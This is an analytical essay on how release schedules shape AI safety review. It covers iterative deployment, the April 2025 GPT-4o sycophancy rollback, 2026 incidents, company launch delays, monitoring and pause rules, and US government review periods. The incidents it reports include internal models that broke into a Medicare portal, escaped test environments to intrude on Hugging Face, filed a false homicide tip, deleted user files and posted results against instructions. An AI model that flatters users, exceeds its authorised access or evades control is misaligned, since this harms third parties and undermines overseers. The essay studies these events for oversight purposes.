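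Expert investigation of surprising results is more valuable than the automated trials, because one puzzling transcript can expose a fault that affects thousands of similar situations. But reviewers facing a deadline are more likely to cut this work than the trials. The trials finish on schedule and produce a number for the safety report, while an expert who has spent a week on a strange result may have no finding to report yet. Holmström and Milgrom's model applies within the safety review too, so reviewers under pressure will tend to favour the tests that are easiest to count.

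## What is learned after an AI model is released, and what can be undone

An AI company can replace a faulty model after release, whereas Pfizer could not take back a dose already given. If users exposed faults quickly and the company could reverse the damage, a hurried safety review would matter much less. OpenAI bases part of its safety policy on a version of this idea called iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps, watching how people use them and applying the lessons to the next release.

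### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise for it was to treat weak systems with more caution than they needed, as the company did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

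Real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. A one-in-a-million fault would probably not appear even in 30,000 test runs. But if a company that receives 100 million requests a day releases a new model for 1% of those requests, the fault will occur about seven times in the first week. Users also bring situations that no tester thought of. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same polite email can be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it and what they attach.

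Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. Teachers who dealt with essays written by ChatGPT in 2023 had some practice before stronger models arrived. If a company kept its models secret for three years and then released the strongest, nobody outside the company would have had that practice.

The best evidence for the policy comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model worked around restrictions when staff began using it, in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole job rather than judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. Improvements on the new tests carried over to safer behaviour in real use. But only OpenAI's staff had the model at the time,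 so this evidence supports a small, closely watched trial more than an early public launch.

The lessons also have to be learned before the next model is released, and they have to still apply to it. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

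OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that approved the new version. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the company's launch tests measured. OpenAI released the new version because of the favorable test results, despite the testers' misgivings.

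The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. The testers' unease was better evidence, but they could not quantify it, just as Boisjoly could not quantify the danger of cold O-rings.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, and a few more weeks of the same tests would probably have given the same result. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers.

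By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act quickly because the fault showed up in ordinary conversation, users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, and every copy ran on servers that the company controlled. Restoring the old version could not reverse any decisions users had already made with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job.

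OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. Afterwards it promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when it could not measure them well. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests it has done so at least once.

### Faults that stayed hidden for weeks

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal model to research Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing billions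 of training and evaluation runs.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only after nine days. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

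The facts were still unsettled. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But by the end of the month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

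The other case began on 18 July, when Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, and Claude submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The site's filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

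Both incidents happened during a company's own testing, where no customer was waiting for the answers, so they don't show how long a fault in a public product would stay hidden. Still, the companies took eight and ten weeks to notice, even though they had records of everything their models did. A more useful difference from the GPT-4o update is that sycophancy affected people who were talking to the model and could complain, while the Australian officials and the Philadelphia police had no idea that an AI model was involved.

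The harm also grows the longer a fault goes unfixed. If a fault affects 100 people a day and the company finds and fixes it in four days, it affects 400 people. If nobody notices it for eight weeks, it affects 5,600 before anyone starts on a fix. In the Medicare case, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public after the breach but before its discovery, so anything learned from the breach came too late to inform that release.

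### Why silence is weak evidence

Someone who finds damage usually has little evidence linking it to a particular model. When Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it left the form's name and contact fields blank, so the tip looked like any other anonymous one (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic alerted them. A person who follows a model's bad advice may never suspect the model, and criminals who use a model to plan an attack have no reason to report that it helped.

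Outsiders can sometimes trace a model's actions if it leaves enough evidence. In 2026 researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they used the edit history to reconstruct pages that had since disappeared. Nolan (2026) wrote that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. A single altered record on a busy site would have been far harder to find.

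Companies find more problems when they search for them. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Such a search can take considerable effort, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows.

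The absence of reported faults after a model's release is more reassuring when faults are likely to surface quickly. Suppose a reviewer thinks a new model has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. If 95% of such faults surface within three months, three months without one reduce that probability to about 5%. If only 30% surface in that time, the probability falls only to about 41%.

AI may help to raise that detection rate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour, and users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults. More capable models were better at the task. But the method covers only conversations that OpenAI has permission to use, and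 it would probably be poor at detecting sycophancy, which tends to improve people's mood.

### What a company can take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch everyone to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Switching gets harder as people come to depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

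A company that publishes a model's weights, or parameters, can't withdraw the model, because other people keep their copies. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people switch, and they can retrain the old one to remove its safeguards. Restricting access to the weights may not stop them from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The company also can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies, so it loses much of the feedback that iterative deployment relies on, though outside researchers can study an open model closely and may find faults that the company missed.

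Once knowledge from either kind of model becomes public, it can't be withdrawn. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train a small language model and posted it publicly, although it had been told to share the results only on the company's Slack. Staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had posted a method for making a weapon, OpenAI could not have retrieved that either.

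Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Users with backups could recover from that, but restoring the previous model would not have brought back any files. ASD (2026), an Australian intelligence agency, relayed a news report of a smaller case, in which an AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not put them back. After a computer break-in, the victim still has to replace any stolen credentials and check the system for changes. As companies give models more power to act, a rollback can fix a smaller share of the possible harm.

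### Risk before the release date

The model that entered the Medicare portal was internal and not intended for release, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal model was also the main cause of the Hugging Face intrusion. Postponing a public launch would not have prevented either event, because a safety review just before release comes after months of training, testing and internal deployment.

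A delay still protects the public from faults in the released product and keeps the model away from criminals. But if staff keep using the model, a three-month delay adds three months of internal risk. Employees may also give it access to code and computing systems that customers could not. Only a review before internal use, or before training continues, can deal with that risk in advance. Schedule pressure on internal use is also harder for outsiders to see, since they seldom know when staff started using a model.

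Internal deployment is small and easy to stop, provided someone is monitoring the right activity. On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. The Medicare breach was by then a month old, but OpenAI had not yet discovered it. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because the breach happened in training and evaluation rather than in staff use.

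### How aviation and medicine report failures

U.S. airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. The board's investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish a probable cause. Drug companies must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it.

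Neither system is quick or complete. Doctors in the United States generally don't have to report side effects, and a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of studies from several countries found that a median of 94% went unreported. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But investigators outside Boeing were already working on the cause after the first crash.

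Compulsory reporting for AI is much narrower. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but defines them mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, which probably leaves out a false police tip. OpenAI introduced a voluntary system in September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. There is no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify someone outside the company, as it did in Australia.

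OpenAI's staff decide which incidents to publish, and NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that the company acknowledged some earlier ones only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI warns that the published cases do not show how often its models misbehave. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by the number of flights to see whether flying is getting safer, but nobody outside an AI company can do the same for its models.

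## Release dates and safety review inside AI companies

AI companies rarely publish when each safety review began, which tests their staff dropped or what launch date their leaders had in mind. Outsiders therefore depend on employees who talk to reporters and on the companies' own announcements.

### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the safety team had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. Leaders had set the May date, and team members felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet it, according to The Decoder's summary of the Post's report, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited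 employees to a launch party before the testing began.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". According to Futurism, a member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that staff had completed all the tests, helped by "dry runs". The same person admitted that the schedule was squeezed and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

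Both sides could be right. A team that has rehearsed can get through a fixed list of tests in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. The party shows that leaders expected the model to pass, but not that they were ready to ignore a failure. Still, anyone who found a problem that week would have known how unwelcome it was.

OpenAI published the results of its GPT-4o safety review in August, 87 days after the model's launch. It rated the model low risk in three of four categories and borderline medium risk in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model with those ratings.

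In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. The tests the Post described covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so spending longer on them would probably have revealed little about how the model responds to someone in distress.

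OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode at the launch and promised it within weeks, but later postponed it, partly for more safety work. Leaders could evidently still hold back a feature after announcing a date.

### Six months for GPT-4 and days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that testers had only days to examine o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

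The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists two more complaints from the same report. OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialised data to see whether an attacker could make them more dangerous, but had done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested checkpoints rather than the released models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automation had helped the company balance speed and thoroughness well.

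METR tested o3 before its release and said publicly that it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

OpenAI cited automation in its safety policy as well as to the newspaper. The policy, updated four days after the report, described a growing set of automated evaluations meant to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside "deep dives" by experts. But automation alone is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Suppose GPT-4's review took 26 weeks and the work that computers can now do takes no time. The same staff could finish in one week only if the work still done by people had taken up no more than one of the original 26 weeks, or about 4%.

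The comparison also exaggerates what o3's testers lost. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, which later testers could reuse, and OpenAI spent part of those six months making the model safer. A few days may be enough to rerun known tests on a new model, but nobody probably had a test for the capabilities that took two months to find.

### Safety documents that came after the launch

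Other companies have released models before publishing an account of their safety. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a commitment made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

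Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety document, and researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

Staff may have finished the tests on time and fallen behind only on the documents, which are easy to postpone when a release date is close. But customers used both models for weeks with only the company's word that the tests had happened. Writing down the results can also expose a gap in the argument, which helps most while leaders can still change their minds.

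### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented complaint about a release schedule, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 to say that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during capability tests. They sent the email months before OpenAI's models attacked other companies. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times viewed messages from the exchange and published a report on 29 September, and DT Next reprinted it. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

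Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company took security reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The statement as quoted did not dispute the exchange. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its report discloses.)

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

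The Times connects the warnings to the intrusion only by their order in time. The case for a closer link comes mostly from OpenAI. After expanding its monitoring, the company replayed the recorded activity through the new system. In the replay, the alert to the security team came about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

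When another model reached the internet during training in September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the system raised it. So good monitoring in July would probably have given staff time to intervene.

It is less clear that the employees would have got such monitoring if the executives had agreed with them. OpenAI built the new system after the attack, when it knew what it had missed, and a system rushed out in the spring might have been much worse. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Google's did so in May, and the company disclosed it in September after The Wall Street Journal asked. Nobody has published similar emails from those companies, so it is unclear whether they were in just as much of a hurry or whether the escapes had little to do with release dates.

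The emails show that executives cited the release schedule as a reason to continue when employees asked about monitoring. Like the slides about Columbia's launch schedule, they were written before the accident, so hindsight can't have influenced them. The replay makes it plausible that the schedule caused the intrusion, but this is still unproven.

### When companies waited

Companies have also postponed models when they had commercial reasons to hurry. Their stated reasons vary, as does what they postponed.

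| Company and date | What waited | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Possible help with biological weapons | About a week |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mythos | Safety | Four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of models meant for release | Hugging Face and a stronger model | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
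| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding what users had authorised | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of some new models | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided whether to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet for safety testing. The company's safety team had warned him that the model might help people make biological weapons. At the time, rivals were preparing launches and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, he told the team to take the time it needed. The team tested the model for almost a week and concluded that it was less capable than they had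 feared. Anthropic then released it, after a delay that Amodei called "painful".

Altman made a similar decision in July 2025, when he postponed the release of gpt-oss days before it was due. He said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were out. OpenAI released the model in August. This is the clearest case of a leader delaying a publicly announced release to allow more safety testing.

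The training pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In August OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security work caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

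OpenAI paused work again after a model exploited a network misconfiguration on 20 September to get limited internet access. Staff halted training and evaluation of the most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that frontier training now has no live internet connection and that a central control can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

During that pause the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. CBS News reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. So the persistence that would have made it more useful to customers was closely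 related to the fault that stopped its release, and OpenAI couldn't simply remove the fault and keep the persistence.

The decision was probably easier than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due at the White House, and a release so soon after the company had paused training might have been embarrassing.

Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release Model 2,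 an internal model that seemed stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. He also said the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and could extend that delay. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delays. The company reassigned dozens of researchers and engineers to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in all.

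Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic began a 14-day minimum waiting period before using a newly trained model in research on future models. Safety research is exempt.

### What the delays cost

A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Amodei cited the four-month wait for Mythos in defence of Anthropic's safety record. Amodei has said the wait probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei says six weeks matters because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

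Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. The company had also launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut, so the products that mattered most for the listing were already on sale. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

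### Leaks and announcements

Employees have more reason to contact a reporter when they think a safety review went badly than when they had enough time for it. Companies like to announce delays that show them putting safety first. The public record therefore overrepresents the worst reviews and the most flattering delays, and it probably leaves out most ordinary launches.

The number of news stories about hurried safety reviews can't show how common such reviews are, because only some of them leak. Suppose a company has released 40 models and reporters have exposed three hurried reviews. If 30% of hurried reviews leak, the company hurried the reviews of about 10 models, but if only 10% leak, it hurried about 30.

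Anonymous accounts add to the difficulty because outsiders can't tell how much of a review each source saw. A tester who was given three days, for example, may not know that another team had three weeks. Such accounts can still be accurate, since sources may stay anonymous because they fear for their jobs. The GPT-4o account became more credible when a member of OpenAI's team agreed that the schedule had been squeezed.

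To find out whether deadlines make releases less safe, researchers would need the planned date, the original test plan, the tests staff dropped and the faults found later for each launch, including launches that went well. They would also have to account for model capability, since companies may spend longer testing the models that worry them most. Nobody has published such a comparison.

Litigation may make some of the records public. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported. The state called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these claims yet, but the case could give lawyers access to internal messages about schedules.

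The outside assessors OpenAI took on that month will find such messages harder to get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of them could read the company's Slack and only two of the four groups seemed free to interview staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Still, an assessor who saw only models, code and test results could easily have missed the exchange the Times uncovered.

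### Gates without dates

AI companies' written policies put safety conditions ahead of release dates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. METR also finds conditions for halting development across companies' policies.

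These rules set no minimum time for testing. That is sensible, since a fixed number of weeks would be too long for a minor update and too short for a model that behaves strangely. But it means that people who may have a launch date in mind decide what "sufficiently" means.

Safety cases could make that judgement harder to sway. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Writing one forces staff to state what they have not checked. OpenAI expects safety cases to slow its releases. It has introduced them for training, but in September 2026 it called rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Until that framework exists, a team short of time has no fixed standard that its safety case must meet.

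In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. If it could not immediately apply the required protections to a dangerous model, it had to weaken or postpone the model. In February 2026 the company dropped the central pledge and committed only to matching competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when AI was advancing so quickly.

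The current policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models as well as released ones and includes the company's review before internal deployment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi values these reports because they can embarrass a company that hurries, but doubts that they have "teeth", because a company could choose to write one that revealed very little.

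### If rivals do not follow

OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

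There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a careless company has already released a model that can help with a cyberattack, a careful company that withholds a similar model prevents little harm and loses money it could have spent on safety research.

AI companies know little about each other's safety reviews. OpenAI has said that it paused training, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This lack of information can shorten testing even when no company means to be less careful than its rivals. Suppose two companies each test for ten weeks, and each believes that the other tests for 20% less time than it really does. If they take turns shortening their own testing to match what they believe, the first cut is to eight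 weeks and the next to 6.4. After five cuts, testing is down to about 3.3 weeks.

OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, mainly because it would have to announce each adjustment. A bare promise to match competitors offers less protection. But neither clause forces a company to do only the minimum, and Anthropic's delays in November went beyond anything its rivals had required of it.

### Who can stop a launch

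OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations to the company's leaders, so a reviewer who thinks a model needs another month can only ask for it. At Anthropic, the 2024 version of the scaling policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, and Amodei's role in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay fits that arrangement. The outside assessors have no power over release dates, although governments have sometimes asked for a delay.

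OpenAI's board has the strongest formal check. In September 2024 the company said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee is chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who is not an OpenAI executive and does not have to keep the chief executive's launch date. But the committee depends on what staff tell it, much as NASA's top officials did before the Challenger launch. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

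OpenAI has given more immediate authority to the people who monitor its models during training and testing. Since August 2026, the responding teams have been expected to pause an activity when the company's monitoring system flags it as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's framework has no such default if reviewers still can't explain a worrying test result just before a launch, and the leaders who set the date decide whether to go ahead.

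## Government time limits on the review of AI models

Governments could take the final decision on a release away from the company leaders who set its date. So far, the US government has mostly asked to review new models before release, and it has limited how long that review can take.

The event that starts a review period and the consequence of its expiry can matter more than its length. A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, while a rule that lets an AI company release its model once the review period ends gives the public no protection if the review is late.

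| Rule or proposal | Length | Start of the clock | When time runs out | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Maximum of 30 days | Counted back from planned release to "trusted partners" | Not stated; the company can probably release | Not stated; the company can choose to wait |
| Draft of that order, May 2026 | Maximum of 90 days | Counted back from public release | Unknown | Unknown |
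| Hold on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No limit; lasted 13 days | Start of a limited preview | Not applicable | US government |
| Shutdown of Fable 5, June 2026 | No limit; lasted 19 days | Commerce Department order | Not applicable | US government |
| Pentagon adoption target, January 2026 | Maximum of 30 days | Public release | The vendor may lose contracts | The Pentagon, as the buyer |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Suggested minimum of 20 business days | Start of the evaluation | The company decides | The company |
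| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Probably the end of training | The model may help build the next one | Possibly the government |

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. A participating developer gives the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

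The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the government's early access as up to a month before public release, but the order counts back from the release to partners, which may come earlier. If a company gave its partners a model three weeks before the public, officials could first see it 51 days before public release. The order doesn't require companies to release to partners first. It also sets only a maximum ("up to"), so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still be taking part.

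The order has no provision for a review that is unfinished on day 30, but it states that the section authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so the company can presumably go ahead with the release. That puts the burden of proof on the government, whose reviewers are in much the same position as a patent examiner who has run out of time to find a reason to reject an application.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons could therefore fall outside the order. There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a company that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, but secrecy also means that few people can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists'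 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors but concedes that this would take extra time, which is a difficulty when the limit is 30 days.

### Ninety days or thirty

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

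The draft would have allowed up to 90 days for review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes that review as also voluntary, and reports the industry's argument that it would slow product releases. The Next Web calls the 90-day period mandatory. EDUCAUSE's account fits better with Politico's description, relayed by SiliconANGLE, which said the draft "called on" developers to share their models.

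The industry's complaint is partly justified. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models' horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90. A company that held back its best model for three months would be selling a noticeably dated product, and hospitals and banks would wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their software.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and two months passed before GPT-4's testers noticed some of its dangerous capabilities. Both periods would fit into 90 days but not 30.

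Thirty days may well be enough for the review the order calls for, since reviewers with enough computing power can run a fixed benchmark of hacking skills in days. It is probably too short to find out whether a model is safe more broadly, but the order doesn't call for that.

### The unpublished framework

The president's order gave the agencies 60 days to write the framework. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on schedule, by 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

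Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. If so, the agencies met their deadline without clearly defining which models the framework covers, which is one of the hardest parts of the job.

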